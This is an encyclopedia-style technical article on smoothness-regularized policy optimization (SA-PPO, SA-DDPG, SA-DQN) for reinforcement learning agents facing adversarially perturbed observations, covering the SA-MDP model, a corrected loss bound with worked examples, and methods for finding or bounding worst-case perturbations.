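# Smoothness-regularized policy optimization for robust reinforcement learning

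## Reinforcement learning agents that act on perturbed observations

Smoothness-regularized policy optimization is a family of methods for training reinforcement learning agents whose behavior changes little when their observations change little. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment (points in a video game, for example, or distance covered by a simulated robot). Deep reinforcement learning computes the agent's actions with a neural network, whose output can change greatly after a small change in its input. A robot whose joint sensor reads slightly high may therefore put its foot in the wrong place, and an attacker who can tamper with the readings may pick the errors that do the most damage. Smoothness-regularized methods address both problems by adding a term to the training loss that grows when the network's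 output differs between nearby observations.

### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles and velocities, the action might be the torques at the joints, and the reward might be the forward speed. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which can be stochastic, giving each action a probability π(a|s), or deterministic, giving a single action π(s).

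The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away is weighted at about 37%. Researchers train agents on the discounted sum of rewards but usually report the undiscounted total over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. This total is called the clean return, or natural reward, when the observations are unperturbed, and the return under attack when an attacker perturbs them.

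The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the advantage of an action as Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the policy would do anyway. An attacker who perturbs observations wants the agent to take an action that has a low Q-value in the agent's true state.

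### PPO, DDPG and DQN

Much of the work on smoothness regularizers starts from one of three training algorithms, and the definition of a change in output depends on the algorithm.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a stochastic policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, used a network that outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its action. Training alternates between running the current policy to collect data and improving it on those data. For each recorded action the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and it maximizes the average of

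min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Â ),

where  is an estimate of the action's advantage, which PPO gets with the help of a learned value function, and c is a small number such as 0.2. If the action turned out better than expected, the objective rises with ρ up to 1.2 and then goes flat. If it turned out worse, the objective goes flat once ρ has fallen to 0.8. Either way a single update gains nothing by moving the policy further. The clip matters a good deal: on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the same objective averaged −0.39 without it and 0.82 with it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a cheap approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. But this limit compares the policy with its own earlier version *at the same state*. It does nothing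 to stop one version of the policy from behaving very differently at two neighboring states, and that is the weakness an attacker on observations exploits.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015), is a method for continuous actions such as torques. It trains two networks together, an actor that maps each state to one action and a critic that estimates Q(s, a). For each stored step in which action a led from s to s′ with reward r, training moves the critic's estimate of Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), which is computed with slowly updated copies of both networks to keep the target stable. The algorithm computes the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate of Q, and adjusts the actor's weights to move the action that way. Because the policy is deterministic,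 the agent explores during training by adding noise to its actions.

A deep Q-network (DQN) agent chooses actions directly from its value estimates, without a separate policy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a network that takes in the last few screen images of a video game and outputs one Q-value for each possible action, of which the games tested had between 4 and 18. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from some random moves for exploration. Training pulls each estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This works when the agent can simply compare all the actions, which it can't do when actions are continuous. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that even with only three settings per joint, an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. For robustness,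 it matters that small shifts in a DQN agent's Q-values have no effect on its choice until another action's value becomes the highest, at which point the agent switches abruptly to that action.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the problem of wrong observations as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to the ordinary MDP a set B(s) for every state s, containing the observations that an attacker may show the agent in place of s. The attacker is a function ν that picks one of them. At each step, the attacker shows the agent ν(s), and the agent draws its action a from π(·|ν(s)). The environment then returns the reward and moves from the true state s to the next state s′ according to p(s′|s, a). At s′, the attacker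 chooses again from B(s′).

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that navigates by GPS. The car is at location s, but the GPS reports a nearby location, ν(s). A left turn at ν(s) would take the car toward the goal, so the car turns left, but it is actually at s, where a wall blocks the turn.

In this model, a false reading can do harm only by changing the agent's action. The GPS error doesn't move the car or the wall. If the policy chooses the same action at ν(s) as at s, the reward and the next state are the same as they would be without an attacker. Every smoothness regularizer is based on this intuition. The next step is to establish what happens when the action changes only a little.

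Other kinds of robustness need other tools. On an icy road, the car's sensors are right but its physics differs from what training led it to expect. The robust MDP covers this case by letting the agent see the true state while the environment picks the worst from a set of transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues consider that model the better fit for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length. If the steering is loose, the wheels turn by a different angle from the one the policy chose, so the perturbation falls on the action. A policy that is smooth in its observations has no particular protection against either problem. A two-player Markov game is a different setting again, in which both players see the true state and the opponent's moves change it.

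The partially observable MDP, an older model of sensor noise, draws the agent's observations from a fixed probability distribution given the true state. It suits a sensor with known random errors, but it can't represent an attacker who looks at the agent's policy and picks the allowed observation that hurts that policy most.

The SA-MDP attacker has white-box access to the policy, which in practice means that it has the network's weights and can compute how the output responds to each coordinate of the input. This assumption is pessimistic for plain measurement error, because sensor noise isn't chosen to harm the policy, but a defense that holds for every observation in B(s) also covers any random noise that stays within that set. The attacker's ν can depend only on the current state and can't change over time. This restriction does little to weaken an attack on a fixed policy that has no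 memory. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the worst ν for a fixed policy is itself an ordinary MDP, in which the actions are the false observations and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An attacker can therefore be trained by reinforcement learning.

### The size of the perturbation

If B(s) contained every state, the attacker could make the observations worthless. So B(s) has to stay close to s, and the usual choice is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm:

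B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, so this "ball" is a box. The attacker may shift all coordinates at once, each by up to ε in either direction. Below, ε always means this radius, although papers on PPO also use it for the clip range and papers on DQN use it for the probability of a random action.

For Atari games, where the observation is an image, Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step on an 8-bit scale and too small for a human player to notice. For robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the coordinates have different units, such as those for angles and velocities, so the experiments apply ε to normalized states. For DDPG, each coordinate was scaled by its standard deviation in data from an ordinary, unattacked agent, so an ε of 0.05 corresponds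 to a twentieth of that standard deviation.

| Task | Coordinates in the state | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 17 | 0.05 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopper) | 11 | 0.075 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 111 | 0.2 |
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | 4 | 0.3 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 11 | 1.5 |

The last two are outliers, and Reacher's radius of one and a half standard deviations is not a small error. The same radius can also allow attacks of different sizes. Hopper and Humanoid both use ε = 0.075, but the corner of Hopper's box is about 0.25 from the true state in Euclidean distance, while the corner of Humanoid's is about 1.45, because Humanoid has many more coordinates to shift. A return under attack can therefore be interpreted only alongside its task and ε.

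### How to measure a change in behavior

For a stochastic policy the thing that changes between s and ŝ is a probability distribution over actions. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of actions. With finitely many actions it equals

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never agree on an action. Take a policy that turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 at s, and that tosses a fair coin at ŝ. The total variation distance is 0.2. Some authors leave out the ½, which doubles every value; Zhang and colleagues keep it in their main theorem and drop it in their derivation for DDPG, so their constants need some care.

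Total variation is the natural quantity for theory and an awkward one to compute for most continuous distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is often easier:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log( P(a)/Q(a) ).

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and depends on their order. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, it equals the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², which is quick to compute during training. Making the KL divergence small also makes total variation small, because TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2). In the left-or-right example, the KL divergence is about 0.082, so the bound is about 0.203, slightly above the actual total variation of 0.2.

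Neither measure is much use for a deterministic policy with continuous actions. If the torque is 0.500 at s and 0.501 at ŝ, the two action distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as for opposite torques. For DDPG, it makes more sense to measure the distance between the two actions.

The Lipschitz constant describes sensitivity in a way that doesn't refer to any particular ε. For a function f it is the smallest number L such that

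‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. A global Lipschitz constant holds over all inputs, a local one over some region. If a policy network has a constant of 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, then observations that are wrong by at most 0.05 can change its output by at most 0.1. The converse fails. A function can make a steep but very short jump inside a ball, so that its output never moves far while its Lipschitz constant is enormous.

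### The penalty

One possible remedy is to attack the agent during training and let it learn from the attacked episodes, as people do with image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that in most environments this either made training unstable and the agent worse, or brought no significant gain against strong attacks. They attributed this to applying a technique from supervised learning to a quite different problem without a theory to support it.

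A smoothness regularizer leaves the episodes alone. The agent gathers its experience from true observations, and the attacker appears only inside the loss. Write f(s) for the output of the network with weights θ, D for a measure of how far two outputs differ, and L(θ) now for the ordinary training loss. Training then minimizes

L(θ) + κ Σₛ max { D( f(s), f(ŝ) ) : ŝ ∈ B(s) },

where the sum runs over the states in a batch of experience. The maximum inside the sum is the inner maximization: for each state, the search for the observation in the ball that changes the output most. The weights then move to shrink that worst change while still reducing the ordinary loss. For PPO, D is the KL divergence between the two action distributions, and for DDPG it is the distance between the two actions. DQN needs a variant, which compares the Q-value of the preferred action with those of its rivals across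 the ball. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting algorithms SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN. Since PPO and DDPG maximize their objectives, L(θ) has to be the objective with a minus sign in front; the pseudocode for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG in the paper's appendix gets the signs wrong, which anyone who implements it from the page should know.

The case for the penalty rests on a theorem that relates the return lost under attack to the largest total variation distance within the ball. The weight κ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting κ = 0 recovers the original algorithm. When κ is very large, the optimal policy ignores its observations, like a car that drives straight ahead whatever the GPS reads. False readings can't mislead such a car, but it also can't steer around a wall in its path.

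## How much return is lost when the policy's actions barely change

A smoothness penalty makes a false observation unlikely to change the agent's action, but when the action does change, the agent can still lose a lot of return. A car that takes a wrong turn at one junction in a hundred may lose a few seconds, or it may crash. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues gives a worst-case bound on the lost return that covers both cases.

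Write V(s) for the policy's value when it sees the true states and Ṽ(s) for its value under the worst attacker. Let R_max be the largest absolute reward for a single step, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). The theorem then states that, for every s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αδ, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] R_max.

The constant α depends on the discount factor and the size of the rewards but not on the policy, so training can reduce the bound only by reducing δ. However, the α printed in the paper is slightly too small, and the bound is much weaker at common discount factors than its form suggests.

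### The attacked policy as a second policy

The proof treats the attacked policy as a different policy with no attacker. Suppose the attacker shows the agent ν(s) whenever the true state is s. The agent then draws its action in s from π(·|ν(s)). This rule is itself a policy, π′, in the ordinary MDP, and its value there equals the value of π under attack. It is therefore enough to bound the difference in return between two policies whose action distributions differ by at most δ in every state.

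Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bounded how much a single update, from an old policy to a new one, can change the return. They needed this bound to train agents that keep some harm, such as the damage a robot arm does to itself, below a limit throughout training. Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality with the unattacked policy as the old one and the attacked policy as the new one.

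The inequality contains a function f that the user may choose freely. With f = 0, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof, it becomes

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ D/(1−γ) + [2γR_max/(1−γ)²] · T.

Both D and T are averages over the states that the unattacked policy visits from s₀, where the state at time t has weight (1−γ)γᵗ. T is the average total variation distance between π and π′. D is the average reward lost on the spot, because the agent draws its action from the wrong distribution:

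D = average over s of Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. The remaining term covers what happens later, when the attacked agent has strayed into states that the unattacked one would have avoided.

Since Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)| is twice the total variation distance, D can't exceed 2R_max δ. T can't exceed δ. Adding the two terms gives

2R_max δ [1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)²] = 2R_max δ/(1−γ)².

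This is not quite the published result. When Zhang and colleagues copy the inequality into their appendix, D appears without its factor 1/(1−γ), and the 1 in their α is what remains of it. The factor belongs there. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so D is an average per step, and to turn a per-step average into a discounted sum one has to divide by 1−γ. With the factor restored,

α = 2R_max/(1−γ)².

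The printed constant equals the corrected one multiplied by 1 − γ + γ². It is 25% too small at γ = 0.5, where the discrepancy is largest, and only 1% too small at γ = 0.99. The error doesn't affect the training algorithms, because a tuned weight κ replaces α in them, but it recurs in later work. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) restates the theorem in terms of KL divergence with the same bracketed term, and Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) base guarantees on the printed α in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*.

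### A task that breaks the printed constant

A two-state task shows that the difference exists. In state G, the good action gives a reward of +1 and keeps the agent in G. The bad action gives −1 and moves the agent to B, where every action gives −1 and the agent can't leave. The discount factor is γ = 0.5. Under the policy, the agent always takes the good action when it observes G, and takes the bad one with probability p when it observes B. The attacker can replace either observation with the other, so δ = p.

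Without an attack, an agent that starts in G earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now let the attacker show B whenever the agent is in G. At each step, the agent stays in G with probability 1−p, and otherwise falls into B for good, where the value is −2. Its attacked value v therefore satisfies

v = (1−p)(1 + v/2) + p(−1 − 1),

which gives v = 2(1−3p)/(1+p) and a loss of 8p/(1+p). At p = 0.1 the loss is 0.727. The printed constant is 6 for this task, so it promises a loss of at most 0.6, which is false. The corrected constant is 8 and allows 0.8. The printed bound fails here for every p between 0 and 1/3.

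The same task settles a question that a reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper raised in 2020, which was whether the term γ/(1−γ)² is really tight or could be replaced by γ/(1−γ). For a general γ, the loss in the two-state task is

2p / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γp)],

and as p shrinks this approaches 2p/(1−γ)², which is the corrected bound itself. No smaller constant that depends only on γ and R_max can be right for all tasks.

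A direct argument explains why 1−γ appears squared. Picture two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one under attack and one not. One can arrange their random draws so that, as long as they are in the same state, they pick the same action with probability at least 1−δ. If they do, they get the same reward and move to the same next state. The chance that they have agreed at every step up to and including time t is then at least (1−δ)ᵗ⁺¹. Once they part, the attacked copy can earn at most 2R_max less than the other at each step. Summing over time with the discount gives

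V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2R_max δ / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γδ)].

The two-state task reaches this limit exactly for every δ and γ. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the number of steps at which the attacker can cause a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which that mistake keeps reducing the reward.

### When the bound is informative

No attack can reduce the return by more than 2R_max/(1−γ), the difference between earning +R_max forever and earning −R_max forever. The corrected bound rules out this maximum loss only if δ < 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, this requires that no attack can shift as much as 1% of the action probability in any state. The figures below are for γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, so the largest possible loss is 200.

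| Largest total variation distance δ | Corrected Theorem 5 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183.5 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 |

If rewards range from 0 to 1, all of these losses halve. The losses in the exact column never exceed 200, but they are still large. A policy whose actions change with probability 1% can lose half the range of possible returns, because over a horizon of about a hundred steps the attacker has about a hundred chances to cause one fatal error. To keep the worst-case loss within a tenth of the range, δ has to be about 0.1%.

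Few tasks are as unforgiving as one in which a single wrong action is irreversible and costs the maximum at every later step. To get a smaller bound one has to know something about the task, and Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, bring in how much the agent's prospects vary from state to state. They define the value function range as the value of the best state minus the value of the worst, both under the unattacked policy, and bound the loss by

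δ [γ · (value function range) + 2R_max]/(1−γ).

Suppose that γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, and that the worst state's value is only 10 points below the best's because the agent can recover from a mistake. The multiplier of δ then falls from 20,000 to 1,190, so a δ of 1% lowers the return by at most 11.9 points. The range of the value function can't exceed 2R_max/(1−γ), and at that limit the formula gives 2R_max δ/(1−γ)², the corrected Theorem 5. Ying and colleagues describe their bound as tighter than the earlier one, which is true once the earlier constant is corrected. The constant as printed can be smaller than theirs because of the error in it.

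Their result follows from an identity that Achiam and colleagues also use, in which the difference in return between two policies equals the new policy's average advantage over the old one, divided by 1−γ. Applying the identity directly gives an even tighter bound. If the Q-values of the available actions never differ by more than g in any state, the loss is at most δg/(1−γ). For example, if the worst action in every state lowers the long-run return by only one point, then a δ of 1% at γ = 0.99 loses at most one point. This suggests penalizing changes of action according to how much return they lose, as the later methods RADIAL and WocaR do. Ying and colleagues instead constrain the average of the policy's worst returns during training, without regularizing its smoothness. This is meant to raise the value of the worst states and so narrow the range of state values.

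### From probabilities to actions

For a PPO agent, the threshold is easier to judge as a shift of the mean action. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, their total variation distance is exactly 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is never more than d/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 d/σ, and for small d the two are nearly equal. To keep the total variation distance under 1%, the mean may move by at most 2.5% of σ. Because TV ≤ √(KL/2), it is also enough to keep the KL divergence below 2(1−γ)² everywhere in the ball, which is 0.0002 at γ = 0.99. This condition is slightly stricter and allows a shift of 2% of σ.

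Pedley and colleagues train their agents with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, and attack Hopper with ε = 0.075. With these values, the corrected bound guarantees something only if the mean action moves by at most 0.0025 within the ε-ball, even though the attacker can shift all 11 state coordinates at once.

To apply the theorem to DDPG's deterministic policy, Zhang and colleagues analyze a smoothed agent that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. Their Theorem 6 gives the smoothed agent's total variation distance as √(2/π) · d/σ plus terms of order d³, where d is the distance between the two noiseless actions. The leading coefficient, about 0.8, is twice the correct value because their derivation for DDPG omits a factor of ½. Pedley and colleagues use the version with the ½. The error is conservative, since anyone who combines the two theorems as printed will overestimate the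 distance and allow a shift of only 1.25% of σ.

Theorem 6 applies to the noisy agent, and that restriction matters more than the theorem's coefficient. Zhang and colleagues point out that the noise can be added only at test time, and that training need only keep d small. Without the noise, the distance is 1 whenever the action changes at all, and Theorem 5 gives no guarantee. A larger σ improves the bound but makes the agent's actions worse.

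The same applies to a DQN agent. Its action at ŝ is either the same as at s or different, so the distance is 0 or 1, and one observation that changes the action in one state makes δ = 1. The sensible aim for DQN is to keep the chosen action from changing at all, and for some states a program can prove that it won't.

### Losing nothing and earning little

Theorem 5 limits the gap between clean and attacked value but gives no lower bound on either. The example in Zhang and colleagues' appendix shows this with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and two actions, A₁ and A₂. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking A₂ in S₁ or A₁ in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

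The printed transitions conflict with the printed rewards. In the list of transitions, A₁ takes the agent from S₂ to S₃, but the reward for A₁ in S₂ is given for staying in S₂, which never happens under those transitions. The values reported in the paper are all correct if A₁ means "stay" and A₂ means "move to the next state", with S₃ leading back to S₁. On that reading, the best ordinary policy moves from S₁ to S₂, collects 1 point, and then stays in S₂ forever. Its value is 100 from every state. The attacker reduces the agent's return to 0 by showing S₂ when the agent is in S₁ and S₁ when it is anywhere else, which makes the agent pick the wrong action every time.

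A policy that chooses its action by a coin toss in every state earns a reward half the time, so its value is 50 with or without the attacker. Its δ is 0, and the theorem correctly gives a loss of 0. δ and the loss are also 0 for every other policy whose action probabilities are the same in all three states, but the returns of these policies differ widely.

| Policy | Clean value from S₁, S₂, S₃ | Value under the worst attack |
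|---|---|---|
| Move on in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 |

The policy in the last row isn't in the paper. It is as smooth as the coin toss and better from every state, but a smoothness penalty doesn't distinguish between them, so only the ordinary reward objective can favor the better one. Another reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked what would happen where the right policy has to change sharply within a small neighborhood. This task is such a case because the right action in S₁ is the opposite of the right action in its neighbors. The attacker can swap these states in what the agent observes, so a memoryless agent that has to rely on its observations can't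 keep the 100.

The example also proves two negative results. In an ordinary MDP, every randomized policy has a deterministic one that is at least as good. This is not true in an SA-MDP (Theorem 3). Six of the eight deterministic policies here react differently to different observations, so the attacker can always cause the wrong action and keep their return at 0. The other two are "always stay", which is worse than the coin toss from S₁, and "always move on", which is worse from every state. One reviewer found this unsurprising because the agent and the attacker are playing a zero-sum game, where randomizing often helps.

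Theorem 4 states that when policies choose each action from the current observation alone, there may be no optimal policy, meaning one at least as good as every other policy from every state. An optimal policy here would have to match "always stay" and earn 100 from both S₂ and S₃. To do so, it must stay with certainty on every observation, because otherwise the attacker would show it an observation on which it might move. But then it earns 0 from S₁, where the coin toss earns 50, so no policy is best from every state. An agent with memory that knew it had started in S₁ could move once, then stay, and earn the full 100 without using its observations.

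A smaller loss is easy to mistake for a better return outside toy problems too. Pedley and colleagues study pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They use Theorem 5 and a Lipschitz constant to derive an upper bound on the loss, and prove that pruning a fixed network can't raise this bound. However, the bound may fall while the agent gets worse. In their experiments, they kept training the network as they pruned it. Return under attack on Walker2d rose at first, then collapsed once they had removed more than half of the weights.

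### What training minimizes instead

The quantity in Theorem 5 isn't the one that the algorithms minimize. To begin with, δ is a maximum over all states, including those the agent never reaches, whereas the penalty is a sum over states in a batch of experience. Zhang and colleagues present the sum as a practical substitute. It has better support than that. In Achiam and colleagues' inequality both terms contain averages over the states that the unattacked policy visits, and the maximum enters only in the last step of Zhang and colleagues' proof. Without that step,

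V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ [2R_max/(1−γ)²] · (average over visited states of the largest distance in the ball).

Pedley and colleagues state this averaged version, though with the printed α. It can be much tighter than Theorem 5. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1 again, suppose the attacker fully controls the action in a state that makes up a thousandth of the discounted visits and has no influence elsewhere. Theorem 5 then bounds the loss at 20,000, a hundred times the possible maximum, while the averaged version bounds it at 20. For a DQN agent, the averaged version replaces δ = 1, which makes the bound useless, with the share of visited states in which some observation changes the action. That share must be below 1−γ for the bound to be informative.

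The bound on lost return uses an average over the states the current policy visits, with discounted weights. PPO's batches come close to this. DDPG and DQN learn from stored steps, many of them from older policies or exploratory actions, and an average over those steps doesn't bound the return the current policy loses.

SA-PPO also penalizes the KL divergence in place of the total variation distance. This gives a valid upper bound, since Achiam and colleagues show that the average total variation distance is at most √(K/2), where K is the average KL divergence. But the KL divergence is a weak penalty on small shifts. For Gaussian policies it is proportional to the square of the shift in the mean, whereas the total variation distance is roughly proportional to the shift itself. If an attacker can shift the mean by a tenth of σ, the KL divergence is 0.005, which adds almost nothing to the loss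 function unless κ is large. The total variation distance is 0.04, four times the level at which the corrected bound becomes useless for γ = 0.99. The penalty can therefore become negligible while the distance is still too large for the bound to be useful. Any penalty also only discourages large values, so obtaining the guarantee requires measuring the distances after training. That means finding the worst observation in each ball, which is itself difficult.

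The theorem also assumes that the attacker has no memory. If the agent has none either, this assumption doesn't weaken the result, because the attacker then faces an ordinary MDP, where remembering the past brings no benefit. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) bases its attack on this MDP. The argument with the two copies of the agent doesn't need the assumption, because the chance that the copies part at any one step is at most δ however the attacker chose the observation.

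An agent with a memory needs a different analysis, since a false observation can corrupt what it remembers and mislead it many steps later. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) treats policies with a finite memory, in tasks whose probabilities are known. The method lets each observation's probability vary within an interval and searches the resulting family of Markov chains for the one with the lowest value. For memoryless policies in small tasks, Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 already gives a similar way to compute the exact value under attack instead of a bound. The computation starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the lowest that an allowed observation could produce, given the current values of the next states. The guesses converge to the exact value. This requires a list of all states and their transition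 probabilities, which nobody has for Humanoid.

Another approach applies when the sensors are already noisy. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) treats the agent's observation as random given the state and compares the probabilities of whole trajectories with and without a perturbation. If the attacker perturbs only the first state, the divergence between the two trajectory distributions equals the divergence between the two distributions of the first observation. This doesn't depend on the policy, so the result holds however abruptly the policy reacts. The effect of an attack on every step is harder to bound this way, because each additional perturbed observation adds to the KL divergence, and the total grows with the length of the attack.

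## Finding or bounding the worst perturbation inside the ball

The penalty at one state depends on the largest change that any observation in B(s) can cause in the network's output. Computing this change exactly would be too slow for training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that computing the exact range of a network's output over a ball is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large networks. Several of them introduced the SA-MDP a year later, taking most of their bounding methods from the 2019 paper.

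Training programs therefore use one of two substitutes. A gradient search looks for a harmful observation and reports the change it causes, and the true maximum is at least that large. A convex relaxation encloses the network between simpler functions and computes a value that the true maximum can't exceed. So

change found by a search ≤ true maximum ≤ bound from a relaxation.

SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN each come in two versions, one for each end of this inequality.

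### Searching with gradients

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), used here to maximize the objective. Each step computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the observation, moves the observation slightly in a direction that increases the objective, and projects the result back into the ball if it has left. In an ℓ∞ ball, the step usually moves every coordinate by the same amount η, using only the sign of its gradient. With K steps of size η = ε/K, the search can just reach a corner of the ball and never leaves the ball.

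This works for DQN, where the objective is the highest Q-value among the other actions minus the Q-value of the preferred one. That difference usually has a slope at s, so the search knows where to go. For PPO and DDPG the objective is a squared change in the action, and the search fails at its first step. With one action, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the objective and its slope are

R(ŝ) = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²  and  R′(ŝ) = 2 (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) μ′(ŝ) / σ².

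The slope of R is zero at ŝ = s for every policy, because its first factor is zero there. Suppose μ(x) = 2x, s = 0 and σ = 1, so that R(ŝ) = 4ŝ². Gradient ascent started at ŝ = 0 never moves, which wrongly suggests that no perturbation in the ball changes the action. At ŝ = 0.001 the slope is 0.008, which is small but positive, so gradient ascent started there moves to the edge of the ball. Any starting point other than s works, such as a random one.

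Zhang and colleagues get the displacement from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise ξ to every step:

ŝ ← proj( ŝ + η∇R(ŝ) + √(2η/β) · ξ ), starting from ŝ = s,

where proj pulls the point back into the ball. SA-PPO takes 10 steps of size ε/10 and SA-DDPG takes 5 of size ε/5, both with β = 10⁻⁵. In the paper's appendix the gradient has a minus sign, which would send the search downhill, back toward s.

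The meaning of β is also ambiguous, because the appendix calls it an inverse temperature where it gives the formula and a temperature where it lists the settings. With ε = 0.075 and ten steps, the formula as printed gives noise with a standard deviation of about 39 in a box that extends 0.075 to each side. Every step would then move the observation to a random corner of the box, regardless of the gradient. If β is a temperature, the noise term becomes √(2ηβ), or about 0.0004, which is large enough to move the observation away from s and small enough for the gradient to guide the search.

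*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that the original code also scales the noise incorrectly. Early in training, when ε is still small, the noise almost disappears, and the search reduces to plain gradient ascent from a point where the gradient is zero. Most later codebases derive from the original and inherited the error, so published "SGLD" results may come from a weaker search than the papers describe.

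Andam and colleagues add a search called power iteration, which needs less computation. It displaces the observation by a tiny random amount, takes the sign of the gradient there, and moves the full distance ε in that direction. If the policy has one action and is linear inside the ball, a single step finds the exact worst corner, because the gradient at any displaced point is a multiple of the policy's slope. On a real policy network, one such step found larger changes than ten steps of SGLD. The bound from a convex relaxation was far higher than what SGLD found. The true maximum lies between the two, and since one step of power iteration already finds more than SGLD, part of the gap must come from SGLD missing the maximum.

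More steps and more random starts make a search stronger. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), a study of image classifiers, tested its networks with 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts, which is far too much computation to repeat at every training step. Even when a search this strong finds no harmful perturbation, one may still exist.

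### Intervals, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to get an upper bound that takes the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit in the network, starting with the observation, where the bounds are sᵢ − ε and sᵢ + ε. A linear layer maps its input x to Wx + b. If the inputs lie in a box with center c and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with center Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W. The activation function, often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), never decreases, so IBP can apply it to the lower and upper bounds separately. IBP repeats these two steps layer by layer until it reaches the output.

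Each interval is correct, but IBP forgets how the units depend on one another. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 0.5, which is a ball of radius 0.25 around s = 0.25. Both units receive inputs that are never negative, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 everywhere in the ball. IBP finds that the first unit lies between 1 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Its lowest value for f is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its highest is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The lowest value would require x to be 0 in one unit and 0.5 in the other.

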